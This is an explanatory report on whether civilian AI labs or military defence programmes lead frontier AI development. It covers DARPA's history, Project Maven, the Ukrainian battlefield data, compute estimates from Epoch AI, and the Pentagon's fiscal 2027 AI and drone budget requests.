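# Defence programmes and civilian labs: who leads frontier AI development

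## What defence programmes and civilian labs are, and how the lead changed hands

Two kinds of organisation develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose systems and sell them to businesses and the public. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and their contractors build systems that find targets, steer drones and help plan operations. Observers disagree about which group is making the AI that matters most. For much of the Cold War, the US military paid for most American AI research. Companies have since taken over most of the spending, while recent wars have let armies test and retrain AI in combat. Armies also buy the companies' models.

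### The main terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, including writing text, producing computer code and analysing images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, contrasts them with AI that has one specific function. Because the standard for "most capable" keeps changing, California's legislators chose a fixed threshold based on computing. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later modifications by the developer. The threshold measures the computing used in training rather than the model's ability, and the department has to reconsider the definition every year.

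A civilian lab is a company that develops frontier models mainly for commercial customers, even if it also sells to armed forces. OpenAI, for example, is still a civilian lab when it sells to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the current administration calls the Department of War.

A defence programme is AI development that a military or intelligence body runs, or pays for and directs, including work by contractors. A clear example is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which aims to create a fleet of AI-enabled drones that fly missions alongside crewed squadrons (Toh and Ayoub, *The Business of Military AI*, 2026).

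The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software platform for intelligence and targeting, is harder to classify. The data-analytics company Palantir builds it. Anthropic's Claude supplied its language functions, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Anthropic's part may now be over. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, then said that the replacement had already happened, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, were less sure that the military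 had found an adequate substitute.

Whichever lab supplies the model, it seems best to split the credit between that lab and the defence programme. The civilian lab provides the general ability to read, summarise and reason, while the defence programme provides the sensor feeds and the targeting interface and chooses what to use the model for. The same split works for an entry in a Pentagon drone-swarm contest that Toh and Ayoub describe. The contractor Applied Intuition leads the entry and plans to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions that machines can follow.

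### Training, fine-tuning and edge deployment

Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In training, a computer runs a very large number of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. A network trained to recognise trucks learns to detect edges and simple shapes in its early layers and to combine them into whole objects in later ones, without anyone writing the rules by hand.

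The first and largest round of training for a frontier model takes weeks or months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The processing power of these chips is called compute.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. An army might use operational data, meaning data recorded during real military operations, such as drone video in which analysts have marked every vehicle. Fine-tuning often takes a great deal of human labour to prepare the examples, but it needs much less compute than the original training. This is one reason an organisation that could never afford to train a frontier model can still produce a useful specialised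 one.

Most people use a frontier model over a link to a data centre. A drone near a front line can't count on that link, since the enemy may jam it. Edge deployment means running the model on the drone, vehicle or device itself. The chip on board has little memory and runs on a battery, so engineers have to use a small model that can do only a few things.

### Three kinds of military AI

Public argument about military AI often runs together three technologies that have different makers and different uses.

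Small recognition and steering models run on drones and other machines. A recognition model takes in a camera image and returns a label and a position, such as a truck in the upper left. A steering model uses that position to correct the flight path. These models can't answer questions or write sentences, and they don't need to for this work. In terminal guidance, the operator marks a target and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight, so the attack can continue if the drone loses its radio link. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon is investing heavily in drones that can keep striking targets after losing contact with their operators.

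Targeting and planning software serves staff in headquarters. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which more than 100,000 personnel use (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In CSIS's description, the platform gathers video, satellite images, radar and other feeds on one map. Computer-vision recognition models, running on computers rather than on a drone, put a yellow box around each possible target. When a staff member picks one, the software lists the aircraft or weapons that could strike it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Much of the gain comes from ordinary software work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

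The civilian labs are best known for general language models. Developers train these models on web text, books, code and much else, which makes them useful for jobs nobody specified in advance. Inside the Maven platform, they let staff ask questions in plain English, and a former technology chief of the programme said they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They also do clerical work, such as helping officials look up the policy on which intelligence they may share with allies.

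The Maven platform contains computer vision, planning tools and a language model, so a report that "AI" helped choose a target doesn't establish whose AI it was. The language model came from Anthropic, but for several years the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a US intelligence agency that specialises in imagery, was responsible for producing the computer-vision models. A strike made with Maven is therefore weak evidence about who leads in AI unless the report also specifies which component helped choose the target.

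### Two meanings of "most consequential"

By "the most consequential AI", some people mean the systems that can do the widest range of difficult tasks, while others mean those with the most effect on events now. A recognition model on a cheap drone may determine whether a vehicle is destroyed, so it matters a great deal in the second sense, but it is far less capable than models that pass licensing exams in law and medicine.

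Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, draws a related distinction between three races among countries: to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy and to find applications for it. She expects smaller countries to be better placed in the last two. Defence programmes may be in a similar position, because an army can be first to a decisive application while using a model considerably less capable than the best.

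The two meanings converge over time, since a general ability that exists only in a lab today may run inside many military systems in a few years. How much weight to give present effects therefore depends partly on how fast general models are improving and partly on how well that improvement carries over to war. But someone who cites a drone strike as proof that armies lead in AI does not yet contradict someone who cites an exam score as proof that labs do, because they mean different things by "lead".

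### When the military paid for AI research

American AI research began as civilian work. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US support for computing, traces it to Claude Shannon's 1950 papers on chess-playing machines, written at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, and companies paid their own researchers to attend.

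Military funding soon followed. At Dartmouth, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reported on the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic and which many regard as the first successful AI program. The Air Force paid for nearly all of it through RAND, the think tank it had set up after the war. Military funding grew substantially after 1962, when the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA, opened an office for computing research. From the 1960s through the 1990s, the agency provided most of the country's support for AI research. Its largest early grants built up the groups at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

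The agency's early managers attached few conditions to their funding. J.C.R. Licklider, who first ran the office, justified AI as a key to better command-and-control systems, but he funded work on language, problem solving and theorem proving that had no immediate application. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives. This changed after Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969. The amendment limited the Pentagon to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. The money to the main universities hardly shrank, according to the National Research Council, but managers began to ask for interim reports and tangible results.

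Speech recognition research, funded partly by the military and partly by companies, eventually led to a product for the general public. In 1971 the agency committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech. Its managers disagreed about whether the results met the goals, and they dropped the planned second phase. IBM and other companies kept investing, and the agency returned to the subject on a large scale in 1984. James and Janet Baker, who had been students at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s, founded Dragon Systems, which later won DARPA contracts. In 1997 the company released a dictation program for ordinary computers that became the market leader.

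### How chips became a civilian industry

The military mattered more to chip development as a buyer than as a sponsor of research. In 1958, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. Mowery (2011) writes in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* that little of the money for Kilby's work came from the military, but the prospect of military orders encouraged Texas Instruments to fund it. Noyce ran the semiconductor division of Fairchild, another early chipmaker, and the military was one of his customers. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, he estimated that $2 million of initial government spending had grown into about $100 million of research and development, much of it funded by companies.

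Early chips were slow and expensive, and only buyers who badly needed low weight and low power wanted them. The Computer History Museum's page on those first customers, *1962*, puts the order for the Apollo spacecraft's computers at 200,000 chips for $20 to $30 each. By 1965 the Minuteman II nuclear missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user. These orders made chips cheaper for everyone, since each doubling of total output cut production costs by 20 to 30 percent.

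Cheaper chips brought in commercial buyers, and the government's share of purchases fell from 100 percent in 1962 to about 10 percent in 1978. The share fell because civilian demand outgrew the Pentagon's, not because the Pentagon lost interest. Manufacturers design for their largest customers, who were now civilian. In 2011 Mowery wrote that new technology, which had once moved from defence to civilian uses, now often moved the other way, and that Pentagon officials had much less influence over its direction.

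### The commercial turn and Project Maven

AI followed in the 2010s. The methods that had begun to work best needed many examples and a lot of compute, and large internet companies had both. Toh and Mullins argue that Washington also contributed by handing more and more technology development to private firms since the late 1970s and losing much of its own ability to build and maintain systems. Both causes probably played a part, though the history of chips suggests that the Pentagon would have lost the lead anyway because of the size of the civilian market.

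By 2017 the US military's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He ordered the new team to start with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS). The team was to get the footage labelled, find the computing power and fit the resulting algorithms into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. It began with six people, and its software was soon in use against ISIS, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

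Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, explained the plan at a conference that summer, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. The software would look for 38 classes of object, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. He called the computer vision that companies could already offer "stunning" and credited university researchers and $36 billion of commercial investment in the previous year, though he was vague about what that figure covered. For comparison, DARPA (2018) announced a $2 billion campaign a year later for the next wave of AI. Cukor thought the military could build what it needed only "with commercial partners alongside us". Government staff would clean up the footage with a data-labelling company's help, and outside firms would compete to supply the algorithms.

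Google was an early partner in Project Maven. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* describes how, within a year, details of the company's role spread among its employees and then outside the company. Thousands of employees protested, and Google withdrew in 2018. A university group in the 1960s could hardly have done the same because, unlike Google, it worked in a field where most of the money came from the agency it would have been refusing. Maven continued after Google left, with Palantir soon taking over the contract and Microsoft and Amazon also winning work on the project.

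## Three views of where the most consequential AI is made

Project Maven combined military footage with algorithms from companies, and people still disagree about which of the two matters more. Some think civilian labs lead because they build the most capable models. Others think armies at war lead because they can learn from combat. A third group expects governments to direct the labs more and more, until it makes little sense to ask which side is ahead. These views overlap, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has argued for parts of two of them.

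### The commercial-lead view

The argument starts from what makes a general-purpose model good.

1. The ability of a general-purpose model comes mainly from scale: more compute, more training data and more skilled researchers.
2. Civilian labs have far more of these than any defence programme, because businesses and consumers around the world pay for them.
3. General ability carries over to military work, so an army does better to adapt the best general model than to build a weaker one.

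Conclusion: civilian labs make the most consequential AI, and armed forces mainly adopt it.

Michael takes this position in the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), the transcript of a June event at the Washington think tank. He says the best inventors have gone into industry for several decades, and that the Pentagon will not spend "hundreds of billions of dollars" on a frontier model of its own. He still wants DARPA to work on problems that might take five or seven years and are too uncertain for any business. Frontier models don't fit that description because investors already fund them.

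Michael also points out that the leading lab keeps changing. In September, as Vincent reported, he called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, which might have fallen behind the frontier. He now wants two or three suppliers at all times. This supports buying, because a customer can switch to whichever lab is ahead, while a government that built its own model would be tied to it. But he also expects the leading models to become more alike. If he is right, owning the best model will matter less and using models well will matter more, which is close to what the other side believes.

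Ukraine's government made a similar choice during a war. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, officials recognised that private companies developed technology much faster and better than the state did. They therefore concentrated on adopting it quickly by simplifying the rules for bringing new products into the armed forces, starting programmes to test prototypes and giving grants to young companies. Experience with Delta, a system that volunteers began building in 2016, supported the decision. Delta combines reports from drones, satellites and scouts in one picture of the battlefield. It became the standard, while Dzvin, an official system that promised similar functions, ran into bureaucracy and corruption and never caught on.

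The Ukrainian case gives only limited support to the commercial-lead view. Many of the companies that CSIS describes are Ukrainian start-ups writing software for the front, and their work counts as a defence programme when the army pays for it and directs it. The finding is good evidence that companies outpace government offices, but little evidence about whether OpenAI or Google outpaces a Ukrainian drone company. The government has also begun to do more itself since 2024, the latest year that CSIS covers. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defense AI Center “A1”* describes a new centre that combines the research, development and deployment of AI.

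The third premise, that general ability carries over to war, is probably the most open to doubt. At the Hudson event, Michael said the US armed forces were at a very early stage with AI and were using it for "human drudgery", such as drafting orders and planning supply lines, and not for work that needs human judgement. He declined to discuss how they had used it in the war with Iran. His account is consistent with labs making the best general models and with those models saving staff a great deal of time, but it doesn't establish that the models determine the outcome of battles.

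### The operational-edge view

Supporters of this view think the labs lack something that money can't easily buy.

1. War poses problems that civilian data hardly cover, such as jamming, decoys and an enemy who changes tactics on purpose.
2. The best data on these problems come from real operations, and they lose value as the enemy adapts.
3. War also brings urgency, users who report failures at once and a willingness to try unfinished systems.
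4. New algorithms and general models soon spread to everyone, so inventing them gives only a short advantage.

The lead in frontier AI belongs to whoever can go fastest from observing a problem in use to fielding a changed system. Defence programmes at war are best placed to do this.

The most prominent holder of this view is Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister for six months until his dismissal in July 2026 (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*). That March he offered allies and companies the chance to train models on Ukraine's battlefield data. He argued that Ukraine had to defeat Russia "in every technological cycle" and that good training data was the key to more autonomous drones (ArmyInform, 2026, *Ukraine Becomes the First in the World to Open Access for Training*). He summarised the general principle as "victory goes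 to the side that reacts faster" (Ukrinform, *Ukraine's defense minister outlines key priorities for A1 Defense AI Center*).

Fedorov also called the data "unmatched anywhere else in the world", in a post quoted in a news report on LexisNexis. He had a reason to praise them. In January he had described them as one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries, according to Reuters reporter Hunder. Still, outside analysts largely agree with him. The United States and Israel have plenty of combat data, but most of it comes from overhead surveillance and from fighting much weaker enemies. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that such data can't replace Ukraine's record of a large conventional war full of drones.

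Data are only part of the advantage. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers work in repair vans and workshops near the front, where they can watch their systems fail and hear from the soldiers who use them. The government has chosen not to regulate military AI, so a changed system can go straight into use. A lab could buy the footage but would have much more trouble reproducing these conditions.

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher, gives the fullest defence of the claim that ideas spread quickly. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for most of a century, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium is scarce and governments can keep it from others. AI chips, however, are on general sale, and labs publish many of their methods. Open-weight models, which anyone can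 download and modify, trail the best models by only about three months. Dotterrer accepts that American companies build the most capable models in the world, but he thinks the country that puts new ideas into service fastest will win the race.

Dotterrer finds support in a Pentagon strategy memo that orders the department to "weaponize learning speed" and calls for the armed forces to integrate new commercial models within thirty days of release. That target shows how far his argument is from Fedorov's, because the labs still make the models and the advantage goes to whichever army adopts them fastest. An army can adopt models quickly without being at war, and Dotterrer worries most about China, whose institutions he thinks are designed to move civilian technology quickly into military use.

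The founders of military AI start-ups make a different case. Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, co-founded Smack Technologies, which has raised $32 million to build what it calls a frontier lab for national security. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, he says there is "no training set for World War Three". Developers therefore need people with long military experience to shape a model's training, because what those people know isn't in the manuals. This is in tension with Fedorov's position, because if nobody has data on a war between great powers, footage from Ukraine can supply only part of what a model for such a war would need.

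Others in the same business stress access. Jason Rathje of the AI company webAI, a former Air Force acquisitions officer, says that military customers want control over the model, its data and the machines it runs on. Sherman Williams, who invests in defence start-ups, argues that a model 85 percent as capable that works on a damaged network at the front is better than GPT-5 in a data centre that troops can't reach. The 85 percent seems to be an illustration, not a measurement. All of these people have products or investments to promote, but they are right that soldiers can't use a model they can't reach.

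### How both views can be true

The commercial-lead and operational-edge views conflict only when they concern the same kind of AI. Civilian labs may build the best general language models while Ukrainian developers build the best software for steering a drone through jamming. Williams acknowledges this when he says that the start-ups "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI". They adapt open models for secret networks and for devices at the front.

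Ukraine and Russia both work on this basis. Steckler and Winter-Levy say that Ukraine cannot build frontier models but has data and a testing ground that AI developers need, which it can trade for access to advanced technology. The Insider quotes Fedorov describing such a trade in May 2026, after he met Alex Karp, the head of Palantir. Partners would train their models on real data from the war, and Ukraine would get autonomous systems sooner. Russia has put its own effort into computer vision, signal processing and combining data from different sensors, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. For language, where its own AI is weaker, it adapts open-weight models from elsewhere.

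Markoff and Michael still disagree about the software that helps headquarters plan operations. Markoff's example is a raid like the one in which US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but a hundred times larger. Sensors, strike aircraft and escorts have to arrive from all over the world, and each step depends on the timing of others. He says models such as Claude can't do the necessary calculations in time and space. Michael thinks AI can already help with something similar. At the Hudson event he said it could work out the best moment to strike a target that people had chosen, given the weather and the positions of US and allied forces. He didn't specify which kind of AI would do this. A language model can pass the calculations to ordinary planning software, so Markoff's objection may matter less in practice than he suggests.

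The commercial-lead and operational-edge views each have a more ambitious version, and these versions can't both be right. Some supporters of the commercial-lead view could say that general models will improve until they, or small models derived from them, beat specialised military systems at the tasks those systems are built for. Supporters of the operational-edge view could reply that learning from combat will eventually produce better AI of every kind. Evidence that drones are improving quickly in Ukraine doesn't settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept it.

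### The state-direction view

This view is about control of the labs more than about technical ability.

1. Frontier models have become so important to national security that governments won't let a company decide whether their armed forces can use them.
2. Governments can put heavy pressure on companies through contracts, bans on their products and new laws.
3. Companies increasingly want the money, protection and standing that government work brings.

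Civilian labs and defence programmes are becoming harder to tell apart, and governments will increasingly direct the labs, so it will soon make little sense to ask which of the two leads.

Michael's account of the Maduro raid shows why officials might accept the first premise. He said that after the raid, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Anthropic's models in it. Defense One reports that he called this "a whoa moment for the whole leadership at the Pentagon", because it showed how much they depended on one supplier. He feared that such a supplier might cut off access during an operation.

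Silicon Valley firms presented themselves for years as neutral and global, but many now describe themselves as defenders of American power. Bego, a researcher at the London think tank Chatham House, calls this trend "patriotic tech". Executives from several large technology companies have joined the US Army, and several such companies now openly take part in Project Maven, the programme that Google's employees forced Google to leave. Under China's doctrine of "civil–military fusion", private companies are already expected to help modernise the armed forces.

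Bego also describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars or discourages the use of its products in defence work. Foreign customers also have reason to worry, because the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services after the United States imposed sanctions on the court. A government can thus use a company to carry out its foreign policy without formally taking it over.

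Some people welcome closer ties. Palantir says in its 2026 manifesto, which Bego quotes, that Silicon Valley's engineers have "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". Michael made a democratic argument at the Hudson event, saying that Congress, the courts and the executive exist to decide what the armed forces may do, and that a private company shouldn't change that system on its own. Unlike supporters of a government project, neither asks the government to run a lab. Michael has ruled out paying for a frontier model of the Pentagon's own, and wants companies to build the models and the law to govern how the military uses them.

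The state-direction view is right only if governments direct the research behind a model, which takes much more control than deciding how an army uses it. Bego's evidence also doesn't clearly show who would direct whom. She describes governments and companies becoming dependent on each other, with governments under pressure to loosen regulation or even rescue companies they consider vital. That could give the labs more influence over the state.

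The question of who leads would still matter under shared control. Historians can still credit MIT and Stanford with AI research that the Pentagon paid for. If a government took charge of OpenAI, it would need to know whether OpenAI's researchers or the army's contractors were the ones able to build frontier models, so that it could decide whom to keep. The view is more convincing as a forecast of who will make the decisions.

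### The questions that divide them

Most of what separates the three views is a matter of fact.

- **How far ahead are the labs in money, chips and people?** A large gap supports the commercial-lead view, unless a government could close it by taking over what the labs have.
- **How much does retraining on combat data help, and for how long?** Steckler and Winter-Levy warn that battlefield data lose value as conflicts change, and that synthetic data are improving quickly. If the gains fade within weeks, an army keeps its edge only while it keeps fighting.
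- **Does learning from combat carry over to more general AI?** If it improves only drones and targeting, the operational edge could be decisive in war and still leave the labs ahead in everything else.
- **How well do civilian models do military work?** The commercial-lead view needs them to do it well after modest adaptation, including in places with no link to a data centre.
- **Do secret agencies have AI that outsiders don't know about?** A hidden lead in cyber attack or code-breaking would weaken the commercial-lead view, even if the labs were ahead in every public comparison.
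- **Can a government make a lab do what it would rather refuse, without slowing its research?** The answer may differ between China, where the state expects companies to cooperate, and the United States, where Anthropic took the Pentagon to court.

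## Who has the money, chips and people

The view that commercial labs lead frontier AI development depends on them having far more compute, money and skilled researchers than any defence programme. Good estimates exist for compute, and the Pentagon publishes its budget requests in detail. There is much less evidence on staff.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, found that companies owned 40 percent of the computing power in its list of the world's large AI chip clusters in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025. Governments and universities had run many of the leading early machines, and their capacity continued to grow by a factor of 1.8 a year, or more than thirtyfold over six years. Companies' capacity grew faster, by a factor of 2.7 a year, as AI became more valuable commercially.

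Epoch's list of clusters relies heavily on announcements and news reports. For many planned sites, Epoch estimates the number of chips from the stated power supply, and it marks some of these estimates as very rough. The list can't include clusters that nobody has written about, which is a weakness when comparing civilian labs with armies and intelligence agencies.

Epoch AI's other count starts from chips instead of sites, tracing who acquired processors made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. To add up different models, Epoch converts each into "H100-equivalents", named after a 2022 Nvidia chip. The conversion compares top speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, so chips with the same rating may perform differently on real work. On this measure, Epoch found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent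 in early 2024.

This second count also means that no army can secretly own most of the world's AI chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the 29 percent outside the five big companies comes to nearly 6 million. A secret military cluster of a million could be among them, and it would be as large as some leading labs' entire supply.

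### What each lab uses

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips but use them largely for other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates chip use at five leading labs at the end of 2025, including research, training and running models for customers.

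| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported because OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of the data centres it rents. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimated the number of chips from these figures, using manufacturers' specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI was using. Because newer chips do more with each watt, OpenAI's computing power grew even faster than its electricity supply, about seventeenfold in two years. The range for Google DeepMind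 is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems.

The median estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Not every chip sold by the end of 2025 was running by then. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five labs therefore had between about two-fifths and half of the computing power in operation. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models and Instagram's recommendation systems probably account for much of the rest, so not all private compute should be counted as frontier AI.

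Even within a lab, much of the compute doesn't go into making better models. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve customers. Those customers still matter to the comparison because they pay for the next round of chips. A Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million is small compared with Anthropic's annualized revenue, which rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The estimates in the table are a year old, and the labs will have grown a great deal since.

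### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon requested about $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Two items in the request seem at first to challenge the labs' lead.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is an office that develops and buys drones and the software to control them. Its budget for 2026 was $225.9 million. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

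The other is for government-owned data centres, and the press has reported it at several different sizes. In DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the "AI Arsenal initiative" costs $29.5 billion. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal". A third figure, $4.2 billion, appears as a procurement line of its own. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows how they fit together. It has a single item of $46 billion called Sovereign AI Infrastructure, made up of three lines:

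- $29.5 billion for equipment, under the Office of the Secretary
- $4.2 billion for equipment, under the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks
- $12.3 billion for operations and maintenance, under the same agency

The AI Arsenal reported by DefenseScoop is almost certainly the largest of these lines, but the overview doesn't use that name, so the match is based on the amount. The $46 billion already includes the $29.5 billion, so adding them would count the smaller amount twice.

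The Pentagon currently buys clusters of chips piecemeal, which officials call inefficient and too expensive to sustain. They want to use the $29.5 billion to build secure data centres at several sites and fill them with new AI supercomputers. The wider $46 billion plan also includes regional centres near the military's overseas commands, containers of chips that troops can move, and some facilities that contractors would own and run. It mentions a "strategic training core", so the Pentagon does intend to train models. But DefenseScoop reports that the request comes as the military is hurrying to fit commercial AI models into its operations, and just running someone else's model on secret networks takes a lot of chips.

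### What Congress has funded

Almost all of this money depended on a bill that now looks unlikely to pass. The Pentagon split its request into about $1.1 trillion of ordinary annual spending and $350 billion that Congress would have to provide through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. The reconciliation part included all $46 billion for AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion of the $54.6 billion for the Autonomous Warfare Group.

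Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, explained this choice in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. He said that reconciliation money allows more freedom over when to spend it, which suits fast-changing technology, and that the department saw some of the increases as one-time. Breaking Defense pointed out that the choice was also risky, because elections were due in November and the Republicans might lose control of one chamber of Congress.

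By November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought any bill that was still possible would have to be much smaller and deal with the costs of Venezuela and Iran.

The ordinary spending bill was also unfinished. A House committee approved its version in June by 34 votes to 27 (Ripon Advance, *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill*, 2026), but Senate appropriators didn't unveil theirs until November. In the meantime, the Pentagon started the year on stopgap funding, which threatened to delay more than 150 new programmes (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026).

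According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the committee's bill moves nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into the annual budget and adds $3 billion for the Autonomous Warfare Group. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion already in the annual request, the group would get about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted, but still about eighteen times its 2026 budget.

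The committee's bill, which is not law, can't include most of the money for the data centres either. New munitions contracts, missile defence and F-35 fighters take up about $56 billion of the $69 billion, leaving about $13 billion for everything else. Even if all of that went to AI infrastructure, it would cover less than a third of the $46 billion.

### How $29.5 billion compares with private spending

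Epoch expected companies' capital spending on AI to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world economy. $29.5 billion is about 3 percent of $1 trillion, and the full $46 billion is 4.6 percent.

In some ways this comparison overstates the Pentagon's spending. Its figure is a request that Congress hasn't granted, while the companies are already spending. The Pentagon's money would also be spread over several years. The Autonomous Warfare Group would have had up to five years to commit its reconciliation money, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*. If the data centre money were also spread over five years, the $29.5 billion would come to $5.9 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of private spending at its 2026 level.

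In another way the ratio is unfair to the Pentagon, because no single lab spends $1 trillion. That figure includes chips for cloud customers, advertising and much else. A better comparison is with one lab's supply. Epoch's list of clusters includes a planned site near Atlanta for OpenAI and Microsoft, whose hardware would cost about $13 billion and provide 680,000 H100-equivalents, or around $19,000 each. At that price, $29.5 billion would buy about 1.5 million, nearly as many as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

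The Pentagon would get fewer chips than that, since the money also has to pay for secure buildings. The chips would be spread across several sites, serve many users and arrive late. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so a cluster that in 2028 matched the lab's 2025 supply would be far behind. The Pentagon would also be a big new buyer in a tight market, where the price of renting chips had already risen by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

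Still, the calculation suggests that cost alone doesn't keep the US government out of frontier AI. With a defence budget above $1 trillion, it could pay for as much compute as a lab has if its leaders made that a priority. But Michael has ruled out a Pentagon frontier model, and Congress has been more interested in missiles. The labs' large lead in compute therefore depends partly on political choices, which could change faster than the industry's cost structure.

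### Why drone money doesn't buy frontier training

The $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare is larger than the request for data centres and as big as OpenAI's entire spending on compute. The Pentagon has filed it under research and development, but its contents are quite different from those of a research budget. In its budget overview, the Department of War divides the $53.6 billion that depended on reconciliation as follows.

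| Purpose | Request |
| --- | --- |
| Buying drones and building up their manufacturers | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
| Moving and supplying drones in wartime | $13.5 billion |
| Software that lets drones work together | $4.5 billion |
| Training operators and other support | $4.3 billion |

Only the $4.5 billion for software, about 8 percent, looks much like AI development, and a large part of that is for interfaces, mission control and testing with real equipment. Solving these hard problems might be decisive in a war, but it doesn't require training a frontier model, and the small models that run on drones need far less compute to train. The military also couldn't later pool the processors from 100,000 drones to train something bigger, because the processors are too weak, have no fast links between them and are likely to be destroyed in use.

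The research label is mostly meant to let the Pentagon keep changing the design instead of buying one drone for years. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps oversee the Pentagon's budget, told reporters that research money can also buy equipment, though typically not a large batch of one item.

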